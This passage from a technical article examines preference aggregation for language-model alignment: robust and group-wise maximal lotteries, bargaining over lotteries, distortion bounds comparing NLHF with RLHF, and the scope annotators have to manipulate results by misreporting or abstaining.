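The set W contains every mix of groups that can be reached from the actual one by moving at most a share ρ of the population between groups. At ρ = 0, W contains only the actual mix, so the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, the lottery is chosen to allow for any one group being the entire population.

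On LMArena, the robust lottery with ρ = 1 used four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. When Khalaf and colleagues tested lotteries on held-out votes, higher values of ρ improved the win rate in the worst-off group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The gap between results on the original votes and the held-out votes also shrank from about 6% to 2%, so the extra models were not just a response to noise.

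In the 51/49 example, the two factions are the groups. Nothing changes until ρ exceeds 0.01, because *a* still has a majority in every mix. At ρ = 0.05, the lottery returns *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40%. At ρ = 1, it returns each half the time, and it would do the same if the split were 99/1.

This last result is hard to defend as fair treatment of individuals, since each member of the small group has 99 times as much influence as a member of the large one. A lower ρ avoids this, but the small group gets nothing until ρ exceeds 0.49. Who benefits also depends on how developers define the groups. A split by language won't help a religious minority that speaks the same language as everyone else. Robust lotteries also violate population consistency when there are at least three options.

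### Different answers for different people

All the methods so far give everyone the same lottery. But a chatbot often has some information about its user from their settings or earlier conversations. If that information identified the user's faction in the 51/49 example, the chatbot could give a to the majority and b to the minority, and everyone would get their first choice.

When groups don't overlap, developers can run NLHF on each one. Overlapping groups are harder, because a user who is both a nurse and a beginner at cooking can get only one response. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group could create up to 2ᴷ training problems for K groups, with little data for each.

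To avoid this, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose an algorithm called GLHF in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. It keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after the user compares two responses. With enough data, no fixed lottery has a clearly positive expected margin against the resulting policy within any group. This extends the defining property of a maximal lottery to every group at once.

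The possible error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of its members in the data. Developers need about ten times as many comparisons in total to give a group that makes up 1% of the population the same guarantee as one that makes up 10%. Adding more groups requires far fewer extra comparisons, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

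Brodkey and colleagues also bound each group's *distortion*, the ratio between the best average utility that a fixed lottery could give the group and the average utility it gets from the policy. If annotators choose by a Bradley–Terry model, every group's bound is as good as the best possible bound for the whole population. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches one, which means the group loses almost nothing. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF.

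This approach works only if membership predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if membership reveals nothing about preferences, no policy can improve on the worst-case bound for a single lottery. Membership can also be misleading, since a church member may still want a secular reply to their grief. Finally, giving each side its preferred answer doesn't settle disagreements about what the model should say to *other* people, such as whether it should help them with a dangerous request.

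### Letting factions bargain

Even when everyone must get the same lottery, factions could agree on a compromise. The maximal lottery leaves little room for this because it compares single responses and ignores how much people like them. *Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022) begins a series of essays that proposes a way around this.

In one example, three people choose a leader. Each person gets a utility of 1 from leading, 0 if someone else leads, and a small amount, say 0.1, if there is no leader. Whoever the leader would be, the other two people prefer having no leader, so the maximal lottery always returns "no leader" and everyone gets 0.1. If they picked a leader at random instead, each person would have an expected utility of 1/3. You can't tell from the rankings alone that a random leader is better, because the rankings would be the same if having no leader were worth 0.9.

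Garrabrant's solution lets people vote on lotteries as well as single options. Each person supports the lottery that gives them the higher expected utility. All three then prefer a random leader to no leader. But two of them can do better by agreeing on a coin toss that excludes the third. The third person can respond by offering one of the two a 60% chance of leading and keeping 40%, which beats the coin toss by two votes to one. A *maximal lottery-lottery* is a probability distribution over lotteries that doesn't lose on average to any other such distribution.

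There are infinitely many possible deals, and a tiny change to one can switch a person's vote, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that a maximal lottery-lottery exists. Garrabrant was unable to prove that one always does.

The proposal also does not help the 49% in the opening example. The majority prefers getting a for certain to every other lottery, so it has no reason to bargain. One possible fix is to allow only lotteries that every annotator finds at least as good as random dictatorship. In this example, that leaves only random dictatorship itself, which gives a 51% chance of a and a 49% chance of b.

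A guaranteed share can also give a minority something to bargain with. Heitzig and Simmons describe two voting methods designed to give everyone an equal share of effective power, even when people vote strategically. One method automates bargaining on the voters' behalf. In the other, voters make conditional commitments to approve a compromise.

In *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, the mathematician lorxus compares lotteries by the geometric mean of people's expected utilities instead of by how many people prefer each one. The geometric mean is zero if anyone's expected utility is zero, so a majority can't leave a minority with nothing. A best lottery always exists under this rule, because small changes in a lottery no longer cause sudden jumps in its score.

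In the 51/49 example, suppose each faction gives its favourite a utility of 1 and its last choice 0. If the majority considers response b worthless, the best lottery returns response a 51% of the time and b 49%. If the majority considers b half as good as a, the best lottery returns b 98% of the time. Adjusting the split in this way is a more sensible compromise than any fixed split, but it requires knowing how much people like each response, which their rankings don't show. It also gives the majority a reason to pretend that b is worthless.

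## Average welfare and distortion

Comparisons can't fully determine which response gives people the most utility on average, because that also depends on how much they like each one. Suppose a chatbot can answer a technical question with a long explanation or a single line. For 18.7% of annotators, the explanation has a utility of 1 and the one-line answer 0. For the other 81.3%, the one-line answer has a utility of 0.1 and the explanation 0. The explanation's average utility is 0.187, more than twice the one-line answer's 0.081.

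*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model. An annotator whose utilities for responses a and b are u(a) and u(b), both between 0 and 1, prefers a with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). The *inverse temperature* β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 0, an annotator is equally likely to choose either response, and at β = 4.6, they choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99% of the time.

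With β = 4.6, the first group picks the explanation 99% of the time and everyone else picks it 39% of the time, so it wins half of all comparisons. Swapping the two answers gives a population in which 18.7% of annotators badly need the one-liner and the rest slightly prefer the explanation. The win rate is still one half, but the one-liner now has the higher average utility. Someone who sees only win rates can't tell these two populations apart, however many comparisons they collect.

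### Why inconsistent annotators help

If annotators always picked the response they liked better, the explanation would lose by 81 to 19. Instead it ties, because people who barely care choose almost at random and their choices largely cancel out. This noise therefore gives more influence to people with strong preferences.

This can reverse the result for the 49% minority in the previous section. The majority ranked three responses a, b, c and the minority ranked them b, c, a, so the maximal lottery always returned a. Suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1, their second 0.5 and their last 0. At β = 4.6, members of the majority pick a over b only 91% of the time, while members of the minority pick b 99% of the time. Response b then wins 53% of its comparisons with a, and the maximal lottery always returns b.

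If the chance of preferring a response rose linearly with the difference in utility, the response with the highest average utility would win every comparison. But the logistic curve flattens, so an annotator who gains 1 from a response has only about four times as much effect on the margin as one who gains 0.1. Strong preferences still count for too little, which is why the explanation only ties. Halpern and colleagues note that any nonlinear curve creates this problem.

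### The best possible guarantee

*Utilitarian distortion* measures how much average utility a rule can lose because it doesn't know people's utilities. Let W(p) be the average utility when lottery p picks the response. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\max_q W(q)}{W(p)},$$

where p is the lottery that the rule returns, and we consider every population that the model allows. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

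Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery, and therefore NLHF without a penalty, has a distortion of exactly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as β grows. The proof compares the logistic curve with two straight lines. If an annotator's utilities for two responses differ by d, their expected contribution to the margin is f(d) = 2σ(βd) − 1. At β = 4.6 this curve has a slope of about 2.298 at d = 0 and reaches 0.98 at d = 1. In between, it lies above the line 0.98d and below the line 2.298d. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, it follows that

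$$f(u-v)\ \le\ 2.298\,u-0.98\,v.$$

When u ≥ v, the steeper line gives f(u − v) ≤ 2.298(u − v), which is at most 2.298u − 0.98v because v is nonnegative. When u < v, f(u − v) is negative and the flatter line gives f(u − v) ≤ 0.98(u − v), which is also at most 2.298u − 0.98v because u is nonnegative.

Let p be the maximal lottery and q the lottery with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over annotators and draws shows that the expected margin of p against q is at most 2.298W(p) − 0.98W(q). A maximal lottery never has a negative expected margin against any other lottery, so W(q) is at most 2.298/0.98, or about 2.34, times W(p). This bound doesn't require identifying q.

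No method can guarantee a better ratio if each annotator makes only one comparison and there may be many responses. If the opening example included more one-liners with the same utilities as the first, every pair would still tie, so the data couldn't be used to identify the explanation. With a hundred responses, no method can guarantee returning the explanation more than 1% of the time, and at 1% the best average utility is 2.27 times what the method delivers. The ratio approaches 2.34 as the number of responses grows and the majority's preference becomes weaker.

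Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to a class of rules when each annotator makes several comparisons, even though patterns in individual people's answers might then identify the explanation. The class contains any rule that gives a response that loses to every other response at most an equal share of the probability, including the maximal lottery and Borda's rule.

### What reward models can lose

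Without a KL penalty, RLHF returns the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least (1 − o(1))β, which is about twice the lowest achievable distortion when β is large. They also show that it is at most the square of the maximal lottery's distortion. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their model because it optimizes an equivalent objective.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improve the upper bound for large β. They prove that the Borda count has at most twice the optimal distortion if every response counts equally as an alternative. Taking the better of the two upper bounds gives:

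| β | How often the best possible response beats the worst | Distortion of the maximal lottery | Distortion of Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | at most 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | at most 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | at most 4.69 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | at most 10.0 |

Alipour and Goyal prove the same factor of two for Copeland's rule, so a rule that uses only the majority's choice for each pair can still have this guarantee. Random dictatorship does much worse, with a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of responses. Suppose everyone values one response at 1 and 9,999 others at 0. At β = 4.6, the good response wins 99% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the maximal lottery always returns it. But each of the 9,999 others has a small chance of ranking above it, so each annotator ranks it first only about 1% of the time, and random dictatorship returns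 it equally rarely.

### When the policy must stay near the reference model

RLHF can lose far more when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' bad case, again with β = 4.6:

| Utility | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of annotators | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose 99% of the responses that the developer draws for comparison are c. The rewards of a and b then depend mostly on how often they beat c. Response a wins 4.6% of these comparisons and b wins 4.9%, because the few people who like b almost always choose it. So b gets a higher reward than a, although a beats b by 70% to 30% when annotators compare them directly.

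This matters only if the policy can't return c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. Suppose the reference policy returns a and b about equally often, and c so rarely that the limit on KL divergence rules it out. RLHF then returns b almost every time, although b has only about a fifth of a's average utility. NLHF compares a and b directly and returns a. In cases like this, RLHF's loss grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, it can exceed a factor of 600, while NLHF's bound is 5.

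NLHF keeps its bound because the proof requires only a policy that doesn't lose to the best one available. If both players must stay within the same KL limit, the equilibrium policy doesn't lose to any policy within that limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The argument also covers the usual KL penalty. If a rival beat the equilibrium policy without moving further from the reference policy, its penalty would be no larger, so it would also win the penalized game, which is impossible at equilibrium.

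With a penalty, though, the guarantee compares NLHF only with policies that are at least as close to the reference policy. If the penalty is so strong that training changes nothing, NLHF meets the guarantee automatically, even if the reference policy is terrible.

Oko and colleagues trace RLHF's exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the ones the reference policy produces. They study RLHF with capped rewards and find that, in a representative range of penalty strengths, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to βB. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, RLHF is within a constant factor of the optimum. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses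 rather than reusing comparisons of another model's.

If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β, while NLHF's bound stays the same as long as every pair appears. Gölz and colleagues find this worrying for Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a leaderboard that, like RLHF, fits Bradley–Terry scores and that shows users new and highly ranked models more often.

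### If voters never make mistakes

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voters who always rank options in the order of their utilities. In this classical model, someone who slightly prefers a to b gives the same ranking as someone who strongly prefers a. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to one, because otherwise one voter's utilities could outweigh everyone else's.

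Even then, distortion grows with the number of options, m. It is proportional to m² for the best deterministic rules and to √m for the best randomized rules. Plurality, which elects the option with the most first choices, is among the best deterministic rules, while Borda's rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule can have arbitrarily high distortion.

The maximal lottery is one of those Condorcet-consistent rules. Suppose 500 annotators rank three responses in the order b, a, c, another 500 rank them c, a, b, and one ranks a first. Response a beats each of the others by 501 to 500, so the maximal lottery always returns it. If everyone cares only about their first choice, b and c each have 500 times the average utility of a. With more annotators, the ratio can be as large as we like.

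The Bradley–Terry model rules this out. People who care only about their first choice would pick each of the other two half the time. At β = 4.6, response a would then win only about a quarter of its comparisons with b or c, and the maximal lottery would never return it.

The better guarantee therefore depends on how people choose when they hardly care. If they always pick the shorter response, for instance, their choices don't cancel out. In the opening example, if the 81.3% always chose the one-liner and it was worth only 0.01 to them, the maximal lottery would always return the one-liner, which would have 1/23 of the explanation's average utility.

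### Distances instead of utilities

*Metric distortion* still assumes error-free rankings but restricts the preferences annotators can have. It places annotators and responses at points in an unknown space, and annotators prefer closer responses. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. A rule's metric distortion is the worst-case ratio between the average distance from annotators to the rule's output and the lowest average distance for any response.

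Two annotators are enough to cause a loss. Suppose one prefers a 100-word answer, the other prefers a 300-word answer, and a rule returns the longer one. If their ideal lengths are 100 and 200 words respectively, the longer answer is off by 150 words on average and the shorter one by only 50. A rule that returned the shorter answer could be wrong by the same factor, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. A coin toss is off by 100 words on average, a ratio of 2.

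A Condorcet winner has distortion at most 3. Let w be the Condorcet winner, o the response with the lowest average distance from the annotators, and D the distance between w and o. At least half of the annotators are closer to w than to o, so they are at least D/2 from o, and the average distance to o is at least D/4. Replacing o with w doesn't increase the distance for these annotators, and increases it by at most D for everyone else. The average therefore rises by at most D/2, which is no more than twice the average distance to o, so the average distance to w is at most three times the average distance to o.

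*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proves that every maximal lottery has a metric distortion of at most 3, even when it mixes responses. No rule that uses only pairwise shares can do better. Random dictatorship and the best deterministic rules also achieve 3.

A maximal lottery's guarantee bounds its average cost over draws, so a single draw can be worse. But *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) shows that every response a maximal lottery can return has a cost at most a constant multiple of the best response's cost.

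### Getting below 3

The maximal lottery and random dictatorship both have a distortion of 3, but they perform badly in different situations. Suppose annotators compare a 100-word answer with a 300-word one. Of these annotators, 500 want exactly 100 words, while 501 want 200 and slightly favour the longer answer. The maximal lottery always returns the longer answer, whose total distance from the lengths annotators want is almost three times that of the shorter one. Random dictatorship returns each answer about half the time, so its expected total distance is about twice that of the shorter answer.

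In the opposite case, 100 annotators each have a different favourite response, and all of them like one shared response almost as much. Each annotator is at distance 1 from both their favourite and the shared response, but at distance 3 from everyone else's favourite. Random dictatorship gives an average distance of 2.98, while the maximal lottery always returns the shared response, which is at distance 1 from everyone.

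Charikar and colleagues show that the maximal lottery's distortion comes close to 3 only when nearly half of the annotators are tightly clustered around the best response. A randomly chosen annotator's opinion is then very useful. They therefore mix the maximal lottery with a new rule called RaDiUS, which excludes responses that do badly in pairwise comparisons and then returns a random annotator's favourite among the rest. The mixture has a distortion below 2.753 and was the first rule to improve on 3 by a fixed amount.

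*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) and *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) independently reached a distortion of 2.5 by tossing a coin to choose between the maximal lottery and another rule. That rule gives each response points for each annotator who ranks it first. Annotators then gradually remove points from the response they like least among those with points left. The rule picks each response with probability proportional to its average score during this process. *Half Veto* also proves that changing the weights in the mixture can't improve on 2.5.

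The next improvements came from changing the margin game. In a *stable k-lottery*, one player draws k responses from a lottery, the opponent names one response, and a random annotator picks the best of all k + 1. With k = 1 this is the maximal lottery. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) chooses k at random. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the game further and reaches a distortion of 2.1248, using proof ideas that came mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. By November 2026, according to *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026), the best guarantee was 2.1246, close to the proven lower limit of 2.1126.

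The case k = 2 may be the most useful for training language models. Cai and colleagues prove that it has a distortion of 7/3, and it requires only the share of annotators who like each response best in every group of three. Developers could estimate these shares directly by asking annotators to pick the best of three responses.

The metric assumption is hard to justify for some prompts. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person likes both x and y, and another likes x, the second person can't be far from y. For example, when a user is grieving, a believer may find both a religious and a secular reply comforting, while another reader likes the secular reply and hates the religious one. If people are at distance 1 from each reply they like, the triangle inequality puts the second reader at most 3 from the religious reply, however much they hate it.

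### What the ratio means for a developer

At β = 4.6, the worst-case ratio means that NLHF delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average utility if the model's assumptions hold, but it may do much better with real annotators. In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, for instance, its average distortion for the worst-off group was only 1.28.

A better floor doesn't guarantee a better result on every prompt either. Consider these utilities for three colours:

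| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of annotators | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 60% of annotators | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

At β = 4.6, blue beats red by 52% to 48% and also beats green, so the maximal lottery always returns blue. Borda's rule returns red if all three colours appear equally often in the comparisons. Red has an average utility of 0.52 and blue has 0.36, so RLHF does better here despite its weaker guarantee.

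The ratio also depends on how bad the worst response is. Adding gibberish to the list can loosen the bound without affecting the choice between sensible answers. If annotators prefer the best answer to gibberish 99.99% of the time, β is about 9.2 and the bound rises from 2.34 to 4.6.

For the same reason, the ratio is a poor measure of safety. If dangerous medical advice has a utility of 0 and good advice has a utility of 1, a policy could give dangerous advice more than half the time and still satisfy a bound of 2.34. The maximal lottery wouldn't do this if everyone preferred the good advice, but that is because it is efficient, not because of its distortion.

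Average utility also doesn't show who benefits. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first response fairer. One comparison per annotator can't reveal this difference, because a tie can come from a population that is indifferent between two responses or from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

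Developers can get around some of these limits by collecting more information. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about people's utilities, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then optimize average utility directly or choose a fairer objective. How long annotators take to decide can also help, since it partly indicates how strongly they prefer one response to the other.

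## Misreporting and abstaining

All the guarantees so far concern the preferences that annotators report. An annotator may get a policy they prefer by reporting something false or by not answering. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship is strategyproof, because an annotator's ranking matters only if the rule picks that annotator, and then they do best by putting their real favourite first. Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that hardly any other rule is strategyproof. He counts a rule as strategyproof only if honesty is at least as good as any lie for every utility function that fits the annotator's ranking. Every such rule works like a random draw from a set of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one annotator's ranking or always returns one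 of two fixed responses.

A corollary that Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein covers efficient rules, which never return a dominated response, when there are at least three responses. The draw can't include a rule restricted to x and y, because that rule would return one of them even if everyone preferred z to both. Any rule in the draw that follows a single annotator must return that annotator's favourite, because if it returned y when the annotator preferred x, it would do so even when everyone else preferred x too. The overall rule must therefore pick a dictator at random, and if it treats all annotators alike, it is random dictatorship.

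If efficiency is not required, other strategyproof rules are possible. One of Gibbard's examples draws two responses at random and lets the majority choose between them. An annotator can only affect which of those two wins, so annotators gain nothing by lying. But the rule returns a Condorcet winner only if it draws it, which has probability 2/m with m responses, or 2% with a hundred. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proves that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a higher probability than 2/m.

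### How an annotator can gain by lying

The maximal lottery is efficient and treats all annotators alike, so by Gibbard's theorem it can't be strategyproof. Here is a profile with fourteen annotators:

| | 5 annotators | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 1 annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c | c |
| Middle | b | c | a | b |
| Worst | c | a | b | a |

Response a beats b by six votes, b beats c by two, and c beats a by four. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the annotator in the last column claims to prefer a to b, a's lead over b grows to eight votes and the probabilities become 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The annotator's favourite, c, is now more likely, and their least favourite, a, is less likely. The new lottery is better for them under every utility function that fits their ranking, so it stochastically dominates the old one.

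The annotator moved a up in their ranking, yet the probability of a fell from 1/6 to 1/7, so the maximal lottery is not *monotonic*. The reason is the same as with the twelve annotators. When a beats b by a larger margin, the lottery must put more probability on c. Gibbard shows that when an annotator swaps two neighbouring responses, a strategyproof rule must not lower the probability of the response that moves up, and must not change the probability of any response outside the swap. The maximal lottery violates both conditions here.

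An annotator can even gain by demoting their own favourite. One of the twelve annotators, who ranked a first, moved b above it, which made a more likely and c, their last choice, less likely. If the new ranking had been a lie, the annotator would have benefited from it. In a cycle of three responses, an annotator with any ranking can gain by lying, as long as the lie doesn't overturn or tie a majority. When a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, annotators with the rankings abc, bca and cab gain by swapping their top two responses, and everyone else gains by swapping their bottom two.

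One annotator among many usually gains very little by misreporting. If we multiply the size of every group in the table by 100, the same lie by one person raises the probability of c by less than 0.1 percentage points. One annotator can gain much more when votes are close. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two annotators rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. If one of the annotators who prefer b reports c, a, b instead, the probability of their second choice rises from 1/5 to 3/5, and that of their last choice falls by the same amount. Adding 498 pairs of annotators with opposite rankings wouldn't change any majority's lead in votes, so one person in 1,001 could have the same effect.

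A coordinated faction can do much more. Suppose 42 annotators rank a, b, c, nine rank b, c, a, nine rank c, a, b, and 40 rank c, b, a. If everyone reports honestly, the lottery returns c 10% of the time and b 80%. If the 40 all report c, a, b instead, c's probability rises to 82%.

### When there is a Condorcet winner

These lies all exploit a cycle that already exists. When there is a Condorcet winner instead, the maximal lottery is much harder to manipulate. The mathematician Rémi Peyre sketched the first result of this kind in a popular article, and Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, proved it rigorously. The theorem says that nobody gains by lying under these conditions:

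- One response beats every other by a strict majority.
- Annotators have pairwise-comparison preferences.
- Everyone who lies has the same true ranking.
- The rule is the sign version, which ignores the sizes of majorities.

Brandl and colleagues proved that a single annotator can't gain by misreporting under any version of the maximal lottery, including the one that NLHF uses. To see why, let c be the Condorcet winner. The annotator already votes for any response they like better than c, so each of those still loses to c by at least one vote. They can reverse their vote on a response they like less than c, but this shifts the margin by only two votes, so that response beats c by at most one. The new lottery can't lose to c on average, so it must return something worse than c at least as often as something better. An annotator with pairwise-comparison preferences therefore gains nothing.

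For factions, the sizes of majorities matter. Suppose nine annotators disagree about the length of an answer:

| | 4 annotators | 3 annotators | 2 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Short | Medium | Long |
| Middle | Medium | Short | Medium |
| Worst | Long | Long | Short |

The medium answer is the Condorcet winner. If the four who want a short answer all claim that long is their second choice, long beats medium by six to three and creates a cycle. The maximal lottery then returns short with probability 1/3, medium with 5/9 and long with 1/9. The four get short, which they prefer to medium, three times as often as long, which they like less than medium. In the sign version, each answer would have probability 1/3, so they would gain nothing.

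Hoang also proves that the sign version resists every coordinated group when people's opinions vary along one dimension. The nine annotators' opinions vary this way, so their example shows that this guarantee doesn't carry over to NLHF's version either. If opinions are more varied, no Condorcet-consistent rule can resist all groups. Hoang's counterexample has seven voters, and only two of them need to coordinate.

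The result for single annotators also depends on how they compare lotteries. With one annotator from each column of the table, the lottery returns medium every time if everyone reports honestly. If the annotator who wants a short answer claims that long is their second choice, the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, and the lottery returns each answer a third of the time. By pairwise comparison, that annotator does no better than with medium every time. But if they value short at 1, medium at 0.1 and long at 0, their expected utility rises from 0.1 to about 0.37. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule avoids this problem when there are at least four responses, even if everyone attaches the same known utilities to their first choice, second choice and so on.

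An annotator cannot gain from a lie that only replaces one Condorcet winner, c, with another, y. To make y beat c, they have to switch their own vote from c to y, so they must really prefer c. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) studies the case where the number of voters is odd and a Condorcet winner always exists. Returning that winner is strategyproof in this case. The only other strategyproof rules that can return every response are dictatorships and random mixtures of dictatorships with the Condorcet rule.

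### How much protection is possible

Brandt and colleagues asked whether some other rule could do better if annotators have pairwise-comparison preferences. They found that with four or more responses, no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof, and neither is any rule that treats all annotators equally, treats all responses equally, and is efficient by pairwise comparison. Pairwise-comparison preferences therefore don't get around Gibbard's theorem, although they do get around Arrow's.

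With three responses, one solution is to return the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is none and no pair ties, the rule picks one of the three at random with equal probabilities. This removes the incentive to enlarge or shrink a majority within a cycle. With more responses, a rule that uses equal probabilities could often return a response that everyone considers worse than another.

The maximal lottery keeps some weaker guarantees. An annotator with pairwise-comparison preferences can't gain by lying if either the honest or the dishonest result is a single certain response, provided that the rule returns a certain response only when it is the unique maximal lottery. *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) proves a guarantee that also covers groups, for rules that return a maximal lottery giving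 positive probability to every response that has it in any maximal lottery. Under such a rule, a group can't lie to get a lottery that is clearly better for all its members. This rules out only improvements in which the responses common to both lotteries keep their probabilities, every added response is better than the common ones, and every dropped response is worse. The faction of 40 in the earlier example doesn't violate this guarantee, since its lie changes probabilities without adding or dropping any response.

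Simulations by Brandl and colleagues suggest that annotators can rarely manipulate maximal lotteries, especially when there are few responses. Much of this protection comes from Condorcet winners, which become rarer as the number of responses grows. Brandl and colleagues also prove that some annotator can gain by lying if no response beats or ties every other and every possible ranking appears at least once. The condition on rankings is realistic for three responses, which have six possible rankings, but much less so for ten, which have over 3.6 million.

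### Staying silent

Annotators can also abstain. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under any deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by abstaining. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries avoid this problem if annotators have pairwise-comparison preferences.

They define an annotator's gain from getting lottery p instead of q as the probability that the annotator prefers p's response minus the probability that the annotator prefers q's. The total gain of a group G, written W_G(p,q), is the sum over its members. For the whole electorate, this equals the expected majority margin times the number of annotators. A lottery is therefore maximal exactly when switching to another lottery never gives the electorate a positive total gain, and in this sense a maximal lottery maximizes welfare.

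Let N be the whole electorate and S a group that is deciding whether to take part. Let p be the maximal lottery if the group takes part and p′ the one if it doesn't. Then

$$W_S(p,p')=W_N(p,p')-W_{N\setminus S}(p,p')=W_N(p,p')+W_{N\setminus S}(p',p)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The first term on the right is at least zero because p is maximal for the whole electorate, and the second because p′ is maximal for everyone outside the group. A single annotator therefore never loses by taking part. Some members of a larger group may lose, but not all of them can. Brandl and colleagues also show that any Condorcet-consistent rule with this property must return maximal lotteries if copying the whole electorate never changes the rule's result.

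Taking part may still bring no benefit. Suppose three annotators rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a, and five rank c, a, b. If another annotator with the ranking a, b, c joins, we get the earlier profile of twelve, and the lottery changes like this:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven annotators | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| Twelve annotators | 17% | 33% | 50% |

Taking part raises the probability of both the new annotator's favourite and their last choice. By pairwise comparison, the lotteries with and without their vote are equally good for them. But if they like b almost as much as a, say with utilities of 1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0 for their last choice, their expected utility is 0.50 if they abstain and 0.47 if they take part.

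Random dictatorship gives annotators a stronger reason to answer, because each one who does raises the probability of their own favourite. Brandt and colleagues prove that with four or more responses, no rule can make every annotator strictly better off by taking part whenever an improvement is possible, while also being efficient by pairwise comparison and treating all annotators equally and all responses equally. This matters most for volunteers, such as users who rate a chatbot's replies, since developers can pay other annotators to answer.

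### What annotators can see

These results assume that people submit whole rankings and know everyone else's when they choose how to lie. Annotators usually compare only a few pairs of responses and rarely know the margins. Seeing one pair is enough to carry out a lie, since the annotator in the profile of fourteen lied only about a and b, but it is harder to know which lie will help.

Suppose an annotator who ranks a over b over c falsely reports preferring b to a. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the lie helps the annotator. If the cycle runs the other way, the lie increases b's lead over a and raises the probability of c, the annotator's last choice. Without a cycle, if a is barely ahead of b, the lie may make b win. An annotator who can't tell these situations apart has little reason to lie. The preference model adds uncertainty because it may also apply the false answer to similar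 responses and other prompts.

Paid annotators may never use the model they help train, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem among them than strategic misreporting. An organized group has a better chance of manipulating the result, particularly if the developer publishes win rates and lets anyone vote, because the group can estimate the margins and submit enough false answers to change them. Keeping detailed results private during data collection and limiting the number of comparisons per person should make this harder, although neither makes the rule strategyproof.

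### Is RLHF easier to manipulate?

Manipulating a reward model with false comparisons often takes less information. In the colour example, red leads blue by 7 Borda points to 6, so RLHF without a penalty returns red. If two of blue's supporters claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins. They only need to know that red is blue's main rival. The maximal lottery already returns blue, and the comparison between red and green doesn't affect that result.

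Under Borda's rule, an annotator's honest answer about two responses can hurt a third that they like better, because red's score rises when it beats green. This can't happen under the maximal lottery if there is a Condorcet winner with both the honest answer and the false one. Apart from exact ties, a group also can't make its shared favourite the certain outcome of the maximal lottery by lying, since its honest rankings already support that response in every comparison. It can do so under Borda's rule, as blue's supporters did. But a group can still get most of what it wants under the maximal lottery, like the faction that raised its favourite's probability from 10% to 82%.

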